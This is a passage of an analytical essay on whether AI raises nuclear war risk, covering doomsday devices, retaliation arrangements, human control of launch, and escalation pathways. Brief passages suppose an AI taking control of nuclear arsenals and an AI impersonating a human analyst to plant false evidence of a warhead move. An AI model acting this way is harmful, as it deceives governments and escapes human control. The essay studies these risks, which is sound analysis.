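The same chapter describes a less famous device, the "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine," which is harder to reconcile with the argument that fixed rules are enough. It would respond to lesser provocations as well as nuclear attack. The United States would publish a list of forbidden acts, keep the machine's computer "well-informed" about world affairs, and announce that any violation would end the world. Kahn's main objection was that the Soviet Union would rush to build its own machine, and that the first rule on each side's list would presumably forbid the other's machine.

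Counting explosions is easy, but deciding whether a coup or a troop movement breaks a rule requires interpretation, which no computer in 1960 could do. A system trained on large amounts of text and imagery could at least attempt it. A doomsday device therefore does not need AI to respond to a nuclear attack, but it might need AI to respond to less clearly defined offences.

### Ellsberg's reply that the machine already existed

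Daniel Ellsberg, a friend and colleague of Kahn's at RAND, thought Kahn was wrong to say that nobody would build a doomsday machine. Ellsberg drafted nuclear war plans for Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, and later leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. "There was a doomsday machine at that time," he said in PBS's *Doomsday Machine author Daniel Ellsberg says Americans have escaped self-annihilation by luck*. He meant the American arsenal and the plan for using it, which called for strikes on every city of more than 25,000 people in the Soviet Union and China.

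The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, had predicted about 600 million deaths. In an extract that WTTW published from his book *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg argues that nearly everyone then alive, about three billion people, would have died. The planners had not counted the effects of smoke on the climate, which scientists did not identify until about twenty years later.

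Ellsberg uses the term more loosely than Kahn did. He knew the stricter meaning, since he begins an extract from the same book with the automated machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. The American plan required the president or a commander with predelegated authority to order the attack, so it had the weapon of a doomsday device but not the automatic trigger.

But Ellsberg's reply does answer Kahn's second objection. Kahn could not imagine a government paying to give a few people power over the whole world, but on Ellsberg's account the American government had already done so by accident. Budget scrutiny can't guard against an effect that nobody has discovered. The careful defence of the claim that AI adds no risk assumes governments get only the machines they want, and Ellsberg's history is evidence that they can acquire a doomsday machine without realising it.

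In RNZ's *Daniel Ellsberg US nuclear planning insane*, Ellsberg said that carrying out the nuclear war plans would kill 99 per cent of humanity and that such plans "essentially exist today in the US and Russia". The two countries have far fewer warheads than they had at the height of the Cold War, so his estimate of the death toll depends heavily on how much damage smoke from the resulting fires would do.

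### Whether nuclear weapons could kill everyone

Physicists thought of ways to destroy the world with nuclear weapons long before anyone could have used AI to help. Around 1950, Leo Szilard discussed the cobalt bomb, a hydrogen bomb meant to spread a long-lived radioactive form of cobalt. In theory, enough of this cobalt could make most of the Earth too radioactive to live on. No country is known to have deployed a cobalt bomb. In a discussion of *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, its author wrote that armies had gone seventy years without weapons designed for longer-lasting fallout, with the possible exception of a recent Russian underwater weapon. The author put the chance of a wider shift to such weapons over the next seventy years at about 3 per cent.

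Another proposal was to build much larger bombs. In July 1954, a few months after the United States tested a 15-megaton bomb, the physicist Edward Teller told a secret meeting of government advisers that his laboratory was working on two far larger designs. According to *An unearthly spectacle* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2021), the larger design, Sundial, would have yielded 10,000 megatons. That is six or seven times the explosive power that Blair estimated for all the missiles ready to launch within minutes in 2007. One adviser objected that the weapon would "contaminate the Earth". Another, the physicist I. I. Rabi, suspected that the proposal was an "advertising stunt".

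Nobody built Sundial. A 1963 study suggested that a bomb of that size, exploded 28 miles up, could start fires across an area as large as France, according to the same History News Network article. The advisers feared contamination, since fires across such a small part of the world would not alone have made Sundial a weapon of extinction.

Nuclear winter does not require a special bomb. Ellsberg wrote that even a fraction of today's arsenals would be enough to cause it. In his description, smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out, then spread around the globe and block sunlight for a decade or more. Temperatures would fall to ice-age levels, harvests would fail everywhere, and most people would starve within a year or two.

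Vermeer's study reached a less extreme conclusion. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. In one scenario, an AI controlled all the world's nuclear weapons, more than 12,000 warheads in nine countries. They judged that some people would most likely survive the combined explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. Even strikes on the places with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The team thought engineered diseases or very powerful greenhouse gases could plausibly cause extinction, though this would be very difficult to bring about.

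Ellsberg and Vermeer disagree less than they seem to, because a war could be as deadly as Ellsberg feared and still fall well short of extinction. If a war killed 99 per cent of today's roughly eight billion people, about 80 million would survive. Vermeer wrote in Scientific American that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

Some critics think extinction is the wrong test. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argued that most of the existential risk from nuclear war is indirect. A war that wrecked the nuclear powers could, for example, end international cooperation or lead to the release of biological weapons while defences against them were in disarray. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* objects that an AI which had taken control of the world would have time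 to find other ways to kill the survivors. That concern is about an AI with hostile aims of its own, which is a different danger from a nuclear trigger that goes off by mistake.

There is therefore good evidence that existing arsenals are big enough to destroy civilisation, but they are probably not big enough to kill every human being, which Kahn's machine would have done.

### How states arrange retaliation without AI

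The American and British systems for retaliating after a decapitating strike are simpler than Perimeter. From the 1960s until 1991, the United States maintained the Emergency Rocket Communications System, a small number of rockets that worked much like the Soviet command rockets. If an attack had destroyed ordinary communications, surviving commanders could have loaded a launch order into the rockets and fired them to transmit it. The crews who received the order would still have had to turn their keys, whereas Perimeter's rockets could launch missiles directly.

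Britain relies on handwritten letters of last resort. Each prime minister writes one for each of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, and the crew keeps it in a safe. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread. The options reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, leaving the decision to the captain, and putting the submarine under an ally's command. Before opening the letter, the captain has to conclude that the British state no longer exists, reportedly after checks that include whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

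A letter of last resort is a kind of stored instruction. A prime minister may use it to order retaliation and may be dead when the submarine captain reads it. But the captain still has to judge whether the conditions apply, and an enemy cannot know whether the letter orders retaliation.

| Arrangement | What prompts retaliation | How it happens |
|---|---|---|
| US rocket communications system | An order from surviving commanders | Rockets broadcast the order and crews carry it out |
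| British letters of last resort | A captain concludes that the state is gone | The captain and crew follow the letter |
| Perimeter | Nuclear explosions and dead links to the General Staff | A bunker crew fires rockets that launch the missiles |
| North Korea's 2022 law | An attack that endangers the command system | Probably officers with standing orders |

### North Korea's "automatic" strike

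North Korea has made the most explicit public threat of automatic retaliation. In September 2022 its parliament passed a law that confirmed Kim Jong Un's sole authority over nuclear weapons and also covered the possibility of losing him. If an attack by hostile forces endangers the command system, the law requires that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance" (Davenport, 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*).

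"Automatically" could refer to a machine or to soldiers with standing orders. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought standing orders more likely. He said in The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through* that he expected North Korea to rely on "organizational steps" for the moment. For instance, a senior party official might confirm that Kim had died in a conflict, which would authorise the release of the weapons. Panda read the clause mainly as a message to Washington and Seoul. He said in 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy* that they should not assume that killing Kim, or cutting him off from his forces by cyberattack or conventional strikes, would spare them retaliation.

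North Korea's constitution, as revised in March 2026, supports Panda's interpretation. Article 89 gives Kim, as chairman of the State Affairs Commission, command of the nuclear forces and allows him to "delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to a state nuclear command organisation, according to the translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026). Providing for delegation would make little sense if a machine were going to launch the missiles. North Korea may still have built such a machine in secret, or may build one later.

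News reports blurred the difference between the law and the constitution. In May 2026, after South Korea released the revised text, Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* quoted the "automatically and immediately" sentence as an updated provision. That sentence is from the 2022 law, with small differences in translation, and Article 89 contains no such order. Babel's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* has a similar headline but explains more accurately that the constitution in effect lets a commander appointed by Kim decide whether to retaliate.

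North Korea put the full text of its revised constitution online in November. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reported that the text matched the earlier accounts. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) listed Kim's greater authority over nuclear forces among the four main changes.

Analysts disagree about how much the 2026 revision changed. The Institute for the Study of War treats delegation as a new development, noting that North Korea had never mentioned it before. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) considers it highly probable that the article only publicised plans that had existed for years. Both could be right, since North Korea may have had the plans long before it published them.

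North Korea's arrangement probably depends on people, but it may be more dangerous than Perimeter in one respect, because less could trigger it. Perimeter requires nuclear explosions, while the North Korean law requires only an attack that endangers the command system, so a conventional missile strike on a bunker might be enough. South Korea has a plan called Kill Chain for pre-emptive strikes on the North's missiles, and possibly its leaders, if a nuclear attack looks imminent. If both countries acted on their plans, a false alarm in Seoul could lead to a nuclear launch from the North without any AI or automated trigger. However, North Korea's arsenal is far smaller than Russia's or America's, so it would not be a doomsday device even with a fully automatic trigger.

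### Whether crude technology was a reason for restraint

Governments held back from building doomsday weapons partly because fixed rules were too crude to trust. A rule that counts explosions, for example, cannot tell what caused them. The strongest reply to the claim that AI adds no risk is that AI might remove this reason for holding back. A government that refused to rely on a fixed rule might accept a system that seemed able to weigh all the evidence as a team of experienced officers would.

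Some historical evidence supports this. Danilevich said that the Soviet military had abandoned automatic triggers because it found them too dangerous and unreliable, and better technology might fix the unreliability. Wohlstetter summarises a choice that Kahn described between two nuclear forces. One was invulnerable but had a 1 per cent risk of starting a war by accident, while the other was safe from accidents but open to a clever attack. Most people chose the second. They might have chosen differently if the risk of accident had been 1 in a million, or if they had believed it was.

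Other reasons for restraint would remain however much the technology improved. Kahn's objection to giving a few people power over the whole world applies however well the machine works. Danilevich also thought that better warning had removed the need for an automatic trigger. The reply therefore shows that AI could weaken restraint, but not that it would remove it.

The effect might be largest in countries that Kahn's reassurance about cautious superpowers did not cover. The Institute for the Study of War notes that Kim has to balance his wish for absolute control against the need to retaliate if he is killed. Delegation gives his generals a dangerous power while he is still alive. A machine would avoid that problem, so a ruler who fears both a coup and a decapitating strike has a reason to want one. At a party congress in 2026, Kim called for developing AI for national defence, though no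 public evidence connects this to nuclear launch.

A more reliable trigger could also increase the danger if leaders used it more often. In the earlier invented example for Perimeter, twenty activations with a risk of 5 in 100,000 each gave a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. Suppose AI made each activation ten times safer, and leaders trusted the system enough to activate it 400 times instead of 20. The total risk would then be about 2 in 1,000, twice as high as before.

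## The argument that governments will keep humans in charge of launch

Even if AI could replace crude fixed rules with something closer to judgement, many specialists doubt that any government would let it order a launch. Peter W. Singer, who writes about the future of war, makes this case at length in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026). The website AI Frontiers published the essay in June 2026, after simulations in which language models readily used nuclear weapons had made headlines. Singer predicts that humans, not AI, would give the order to launch, but he also thinks AI is making it more likely that humans will start a nuclear war.

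Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising a launch. This is a norm about what governments should do, but Singer argues that leaders would keep the decision even without it.

### Why leaders would keep the decision

Singer argues that an AI could start a nuclear war only if a leader followed its advice or had already handed it the decision. He considers both very unlikely, because people who reach the top in politics rarely doubt their own judgement. He thinks they would not let an AI choose a Supreme Court nominee, let alone decide on nuclear war. An elected leader who proposed letting an AI make that decision would also face a public outcry. Singer cites a finding that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of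 the time".

Voters can only punish leaders for proposals they know about, and governments keep much of their nuclear planning secret. But Singer expects authoritarian rulers, who have less to fear from voters, to keep even tighter control of the launch decision. He writes that under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order the use of nuclear weapons. He thinks Joe Biden and Xi Jinping found it easy to agree in 2024 that AI should not control nuclear launch because neither would have considered allowing it.

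Two former American officials reached a similar conclusion in *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk podcast conversation. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, called nuclear use "inherently a political decision". A computer might estimate which targets a strike would destroy, but a president also has to judge whether the enemy's people would keep fighting and what would happen at home. If cold analysis were enough, Vaddi said, the United States could have fed its war plan into a computer long ago, without AI.

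Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the State Department, said that removing humans from the decision "adds substantial risk for minimal benefit". The United States has planned extensively for a decapitating strike and trusts its officers to carry out an order. He limited his claim to the initial decision to use nuclear weapons. Once they start flying, he said, "all bets are off", and AI might make many decisions, possibly including some about nuclear use.

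That limit matters because a doomsday device would act at this later stage. McGuire's argument is strong against a machine that starts a nuclear war but much weaker against one that retaliates. Singer's point about self-confidence has the same gap. Leaders would give up power by handing the decision to a machine today, but not by arranging for it to act only after their deaths. American presidents who predelegated authority and British prime ministers who write letters of last resort have already planned for that case, though they entrusted the launch to people.

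### Why a faster trigger would gain little

Singer also argues that militaries have little practical use for AI in nuclear decisions. Militaries buy AI to save money, time or staff, or to do things they are bad at. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, which AI helped them find among a mass of moving objects. Nuclear weapons are meant for large targets, most of which planners have chosen in advance. Nobody expects to use them for weeks in rapid cycles of searching, striking and checking.

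This is a good reason to doubt that nuclear forces need AI to find most of their targets. It is less relevant to the decision to fire, which an American president might have only a few minutes to make. Some targets also move. Vaddi gave the example of a missile launcher hidden in a forest, which the United States might have to attack with two or three weapons if its information was out of date.

Geist and Lohn (2018) give a better reason to think automatic retaliation has limited value. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a paper for RAND, they wrote that Cold War officials "jealously reserved" launch decisions for themselves, but also that automation did not solve most of the officials' strategic problems. The threat of a huge automatic reply helps deter an all-out surprise attack, but it does not help protect an ally from a limited attack, because the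 leader then wants a response that matches the provocation. Geist and Lohn thought a huge automatic reply would be "a recipe for disaster" in a crisis, when both sides are moving their forces to send signals.

### Missing data and false inputs

There has never been a nuclear exchange, so engineers have no real examples for training a system to recognise or fight one. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) gives this as one reason to expect such systems to fail. Geist and Lohn agreed that the data are missing, but pointed out that simulations and exercises might help, and that human decision-makers have no experience of nuclear war either.

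An enemy could also try to deceive the system. Researchers have altered images in ways people cannot see but that make an image-recognition program put them in whatever category the attacker chooses, and the attacker does not need access to the program. Geist and Lohn suggested that in a nuclear setting, an enemy might move forces in a particular pattern or issue statements in a particular order. It might also find a pattern of missile launches that the AI would classify as safe while the missiles were in flight. An enemy who believed it had found such a pattern might be tempted to strike first, even if the deception would not work.

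Both problems apply more to an AI that has to interpret events than to a fixed rule that waits for nuclear explosions, since detecting an explosion does not require data from past wars. They may also become less serious as the technology improves. Singer concedes that AI may advance and laws may change, which is why he relies mainly on politics.

RAND's view is often quoted in a simplified form. Its press release, *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), described AI-controlled doomsday machines as "considered unlikely". The paper made the narrower claim that autonomous control was unlikely in "any of the domestic launchers or command-and-control platforms", meaning American ones. For the paper, Geist and Lohn drew on three workshops of 15 to 19 participants each, held in May and June 2017, when a program's victory over the world Go champion was still recent.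 Their forecast covers one country and predates modern language models.

### What Chinese military tenders can reveal

Singer's most concrete evidence is a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, the People's Liberation Army. He writes that projects using AI for nuclear decisions "did not feature once". The study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, never discusses nuclear command. Singer appears to have inferred from this that there were no such projects.

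Probasco and colleagues collected documents that the Chinese military published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keywords and a language model to pick out the requests related to AI, then read a large subset themselves. They focused on command, communications, intelligence and targeting, and left most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles and satellites to later work. They did not count how many requests concerned each military task.

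Public tenders are also a poor place to look for a nuclear launch system, because a government would be unlikely to buy one that way. The dataset contains no classified documents, and the paper found no requests for major weapons. The military mainly used the tenders to reach companies it had not worked with before, and they often had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months.

In Singer's favour, the requests are surprisingly open about some sensitive subjects, including offensive cyber operations and the tracking of satellites as possible targets. The silence on nuclear decisions therefore carries some weight, and a simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much. Suppose an analyst begins with a 10 per cent estimate that China is developing AI for launch decisions, and thinks such a project would have a 1 in 20 chance of appearing in these documents. After finding nothing,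 the analyst should lower the estimate to

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) = about 9.5 per cent.

If the project had a 50 per cent chance of appearing, the estimate would fall to about 5 per cent. The first assumption seems more accurate, so the study should barely change anyone's mind.

In a policy brief, Yuan (2026) reviews Chinese specialists' debates about the benefits and risks of bringing AI into the nuclear forces. The brief also covers Chinese interest in applications ranging from nuclear command to autonomous nuclear weapons. This interest is not evidence of a programme, but it makes the absence of such applications from the tenders less reassuring.

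### Submarines and the time to wait

A country that can retaliate later has little reason to automate an instant response. If enough of its missiles are on submarines that an enemy cannot find, an attack on its territory cannot disarm it. Its leaders can wait for radar data, for the first explosions, or even for investigators to work out who was responsible. Automating a response within seconds would add a risk of error without making retaliation more certain.

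Submarines remove the need to launch quickly, but their crews still need an order, even if an attack kills the whole leadership. A successor has time to take command while the missiles are safe at sea, and Britain's letters show that a government can prepare for the loss of every successor without using a machine.

The argument also depends on submarines staying hidden, and Vaddi and McGuire disagreed in the ChinaTalk conversation about whether they will. McGuire doubted that a vessel hundreds of feet long could escape detection as AI gets better at picking faint signals out of noise. He would not bet on submarines staying hidden even for the next five to ten years, though he would still build America's new Columbia-class submarines. Vaddi did not think the oceans were close to becoming transparent, and wanted to know how AI could help submarines avoid early detection. He also said that even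 a 10 per cent increase in the risk to submarines might change how the United States deploys its nuclear forces.

China is trying to find them. Probasco and colleagues found many requests for AI to recognise underwater targets from sonar data, and one for a system to analyse the marine environment worldwide using satellites. The documents do not show whether any of these projects worked.

### Rulers who fear decapitation

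Kim Jong Un's position shows why a ruler who fears both a coup and a decapitating strike might prefer a machine to a general. McGuire similarly said that the Russians built Dead Hand because "they don't trust their people to use the weapon". China may have a similar problem. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article by the Georgetown researchers, says that China's leaders do not trust their military's chain of command. The tight personal control that Singer finds reassuring may therefore come from a distrust that could also make a machine attractive.

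Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes crisis games run by the researcher Jacquelyn Schneider, in which a leader's launch orders may not reach the officers who would carry them out. Some players delegated authority to officers at the missile sites, but in many games, players who feared a total breakdown of command wanted to automate launch completely and let algorithms decide when to retaliate. This is some evidence that a government might consider automating launch, although the players may be readier to do so than a head of state, because the games are short and deliberately stressful and the players are not responsible for a real arsenal.

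The best answer to this objection is that the Soviet military apparently turned down an automatic trigger despite the same fear, although Belyakov's 1985 proposal suggests that the idea kept some support near the top of the Soviet leadership. A ruler with such a machine would also still depend on engineers to maintain it and officers to guard the switch, so a plotter who won them over might gain control of the arsenal.

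### Countries without secure submarines

Singer's prediction covers every government, but governments face different risks. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* (2025) argues that assessing AI's effect on nuclear command requires considering a country's forces, doctrine and priorities. A country that doubts its ability to retaliate has more reason to take chances. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) warns that fear of falling behind may push such a country to add more automation and AI to its nuclear forces, or to adopt launch on warning.

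Russia and China have submarines but also rely heavily on land-based mobile missiles, and Chinese submarines tend to be easier to detect than American ones. Mobile missiles are hard to destroy from far away. In a RAND model that Geist and Lohn describe, an attacker would need three of the larger American submarine warheads, arriving after a ten-minute flight, to be confident of destroying one launcher, but only one or two nuclear cruise missiles fired from close by. Better tracking, even if far from perfect, could therefore frighten a country whose enemies have bases near its borders.

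Russia has responded to such fears partly by giving weapons some autonomy. Geist and Lohn interpret Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, as a last-resort retaliatory weapon that would navigate past American defences on its own. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warned that uncrewed nuclear delivery vehicles could make accidents and miscalculation more likely. But a drone can steer itself while humans still decide whether to launch it.

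Insecure countries also have options short of an automatic trigger, such as building more launchers, using decoys, predelegating launch authority or planning to launch on warning. All of these leave the decision with a person, though some force that person to decide quickly. The objection makes Singer's "no government" seem too strong, but it does not show that automation is the most likely response to insecurity.

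### When a human decision becomes a formality

A government could keep its promise of human control while the person in charge merely approved what a machine recommended. Geist and Lohn expected that once AI could play war games better than people, commanders would probably treat its suggestions as at least as good as those of human advisers. Some workshop participants could not imagine leaders letting a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine becoming comfortable with it. The split seemed to be generational, so resistance may fade as younger people take over.

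Singer replies that political leaders would not blindly follow a machine against their own judgement. That may be true, but an AI can shape a leader's judgement without contradicting it. If software has filtered the satellite data, rated the warning and drafted the options, the leader may sincerely choose the option that the software made look best. The Chinese requests included such tools, among them software to predict the direction of international events.

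A president could also make the decision to launch and still leave machines in control of much of the war that followed. Vaddi imagined a president approving an overall attack option, after which autonomous systems already in the region would carry out the individual strikes. No American nuclear weapon works this way now, but he thought people might see benefits in it 30 years from now.

Some specialists therefore want a stricter standard than the presence of a human. *Artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons* prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which draw attention to what the person does. An article in War on the Rocks proposes borrowing from the regulation of civil nuclear power. Officials would estimate the probability of an accidental launch for each combination of AI and other systems, and keep it below an agreed limit. Human approval would then count as a safeguard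 only to the extent that it lowered that probability. But the probability would be hard to estimate, because the lack of data from nuclear wars makes it hard to calculate how often an AI would fail, just as it makes it hard to train one.

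## The argument that AI adds risk even when humans keep the launch decision

A rule that people must approve every launch does not control what those people believe or fear when they decide. Singer is confident that no government will let AI order a launch, but in his AI Frontiers essay he still expects AI to increase the danger through arms racing, miscalculation and combat at machine speed.

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that existing AI systems could trigger a nuclear war. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin is a security researcher at Stanford. They think AI could do this without launching a weapon or even recommending a strike, by amplifying the blind spots in human thinking, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information during a crisis.

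Most American military AI is outside the nuclear forces. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear operations are "taking a back seat" in the Department of Defense's plans for AI, although work continues on uses such as protecting the nuclear command network from hackers. The department is mainly adopting AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, and used it in the war with Iran. Scharre and Depp argued in 2024 that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks, and they call China's agreement with the United States on human control a valuable first step. But that agreement is about who orders a launch, so it covers almost none of the AI that the department is now adopting.

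### Six pathways to nuclear war

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, writing soon after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, set out six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely:

1. AI authorises a launch, or chooses targets after a launch order, without human supervision.
2. AI quickens the pace of a conflict, so leaders have less time and make worse decisions.
3. AI fails in a system that nuclear forces depend on, such as an electrical grid or a source of intelligence.
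4. AI fills the news and intelligence with falsehoods, so leaders cannot tell what is happening.
5. Attackers use AI to break into nuclear command networks.
6. AI elsewhere in the military, for example in drones that track submarines, makes a country doubt that its nuclear weapons would survive an attack.

Only an AI that authorised a launch would break a promise of human control, and Maas and colleagues thought few states were seriously interested in building one. Everything else on the list could happen while a person keeps the final decision.

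They divide escalation into four types, following the political scientist James Johnson. Escalation is intentional if a leader sees an advantage in it, inadvertent if a leader acts on wrong information, accidental if nobody makes a proper decision to launch, and catalytic if a third party provokes it. Human control of launch protects mainly against accidental escalation, because in the other cases a person may start a catastrophe by deliberately deciding to fire.

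### Conventional war at machine speed

Conventional wars could turn nuclear long before militaries had AI. Some missiles and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so a country that attacks ordinary military targets may also damage its enemy's nuclear forces. The enemy may see this as the start of an attempt to disarm it. Its leaders then have to decide whether to use their nuclear weapons before they lose them.

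AI increases the number of strikes and shortens the time between them. More strikes mean more chances to hit something nuclear, and shorter intervals give officers less time to check each target and diplomats less time to explain a mistake. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet scientist Boris Raushenbakh warned that "total computerization of any battle system is fraught with grave danger".

The war with Iran provides some evidence about the speed of AI-assisted warfare. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day, helped by Palantir's AI command system, Maven. One strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The likely cause was outdated data in the system, though Maven's exact role is still in question. Iran has no nuclear arsenal, so the war did not test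 whether such a mistake could lead to nuclear use. In a war with China, similarly outdated data might list a base that now holds nuclear missiles as a conventional one.

Autonomous weapons could add to the danger. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood* considers an incident between conventionally armed autonomous weapons that escalates to nuclear war. It also suggests that such weapons could leave some countries so much weaker in a conventional war that they would be more tempted to use nuclear weapons. This temptation predates AI, since Pakistan and NATO both planned during the twentieth century to offset a stronger conventional army with nuclear weapons.

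However, leaders do not have to make nuclear decisions quickly, even in a fast war. A president who loses a radar station to a conventional missile can still wait, especially if the country's submarines are safe. Militaries can also block targeting software from proposing nuclear sites, but only the sites they know about. The argument from speed therefore applies most strongly to countries that mix their nuclear and conventional forces and doubt that they could retaliate later.

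### Tracking submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines and mobile missiles survive by hiding. Both superpowers hunted for them during the Cold War, but analysts had to sort through the photographs and sound recordings themselves. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2018) described a hypothetical system that would combine drone feeds, satellite data and social media posts into a complete picture of an adversary's weapons. Edward Geist of RAND told the article's writer that autonomous systems "don't need to kill people to undermine stability".

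A country that believed its enemy had such a system might adopt launch on warning, and a false alarm could then lead to a launch. It might also move its missiles out of their bases early in a crisis, which the enemy could mistake for preparation to attack. The country might respond in these ways even if the tracking did not work, as long as it believed the tracking might work.

The search itself can also cause alarm. Maas and colleagues point out that autonomous vehicles may be able to stay near an enemy's nuclear forces for longer than earlier systems. Even if their owner only wants to monitor those forces, the enemy may think the vehicles are scouting for a first strike.

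Better tracking could also make an attack seem less drastic. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that countries might use conventional weapons to cripple an enemy's ability to retaliate, which once required nuclear weapons. A leader who would never order a nuclear first strike might order a conventional one, and the victim might still respond with its remaining nuclear weapons.

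The temptation to strike first depends on how close to perfect the tracking is. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one. If the attempts succeed or fail independently, the results are as follows.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | Almost 100% |
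| 90% | 5 | 99.5% |
| 98% | 1 | 64% |
| 99.9% | 0.05 | 5% |

An attacker who wants to avoid all retaliation needs the figures in the last row, but the country under threat might panic at those in the second row. AI could therefore push countries into dangerous precautions long before it made a first strike sensible. Neither side could have much confidence in these figures, because in practice the attempts would not be independent. One flaw in the tracking software might save most of the launchers, and one breakthrough might expose most of them.

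### Faked evidence and catalytic war

A catalytic war is one that a third party provokes between two nuclear powers. Strategists have worried about this for decades, usually imagining the third party as a smaller nuclear state, an ally in need of help or, more recently, a terrorist group. Provocations such as forged documents and false radio messages do not require AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) extended the problem to AI, which a terrorist group could use as a tool.

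The third party might begin by fabricating evidence that country A is preparing to attack country B. B puts its forces on alert as a precaution. A knows it wasn't preparing to attack, so B's alert looks like preparation for an unprovoked attack, and A puts its own forces on alert. Both countries are now responding to real military movements, so exposing the fabricated evidence might not stop them.

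AI makes convincing fakes easier to make and lets a small group produce many that support one another. It could also help a deceiver build trust over a long period. In *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, Panda (2026) imagines an AI that poses online as an independent human analyst of one country's missiles. Its posts are accurate for so long that a rival's intelligence agency comes to rely on them. Then, during a crisis, the AI publishes false evidence that the country has moved nuclear warheads to a forward base.

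Governments have their own satellites and can telephone each other, so a fake works only if these checks don't expose it. Panda concedes that his example assumes the deceived country is not using equally capable AI to detect the deception. But a fake that investigators could expose in a day might still succeed in a crisis that lasts an hour.

An American mistake in the spring of 2026 suggests how far false evidence can spread even when nobody intends to deceive. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that a report had circulated across the US military during the war with Iran, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command had used a language model to generate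 it. The military prepared to intercept the ship by force, and aircraft were in the air when somebody discovered that the report had misidentified the cargo. According to Keating, one source believed that the incident "almost started a war".

Jacquelyn Schneider, who was an Air Force intelligence officer before she began studying crisis games, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier for them to feel confident while knowing less about their sources.

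The story comes from unnamed sources, and it is unclear how the analyst used the model or how the error was discovered. Boarding a ship would have been several steps short of nuclear war. Still, this is a case in which AI helped bring two nuclear powers closer to a fight while people made every decision. A rule about nuclear launch would have applied only after the fighting had grown far worse.

### Attacks on nuclear command networks

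In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager accidentally hacks into the American nuclear command system. The film led President Reagan to order a review of the real system, and a directive the following year warned that the spread of new electronics created security risks. Since 2017 the United States has devoted more than $77 billion to replacing old analogue command equipment with digital systems, which may introduce new weaknesses.

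An intrusion into an enemy's network could lead to nuclear use through overconfidence or fear. The intruding country may attack because it believes it can prevent retaliation. If the other country discovers the intrusion, it may fear that it is about to lose control of its weapons, and either fire early or give more people or machines the power to launch.

Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a war game to find out how people might react. They recruited 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary country in a dispute over territory with a comparable nuclear power. The researchers randomly assigned teams to one of four conditions:

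| Condition | Can break into the enemy's nuclear command network | Has a weakness in its own network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No |

The game included a low-intensity crisis and a high-intensity one. The researchers recorded whether teams used nuclear weapons, put nuclear forces on alert, predelegated launch authority, relied on automation, or began a counterforce campaign, meaning an attack on the enemy's nuclear arsenal by any means.

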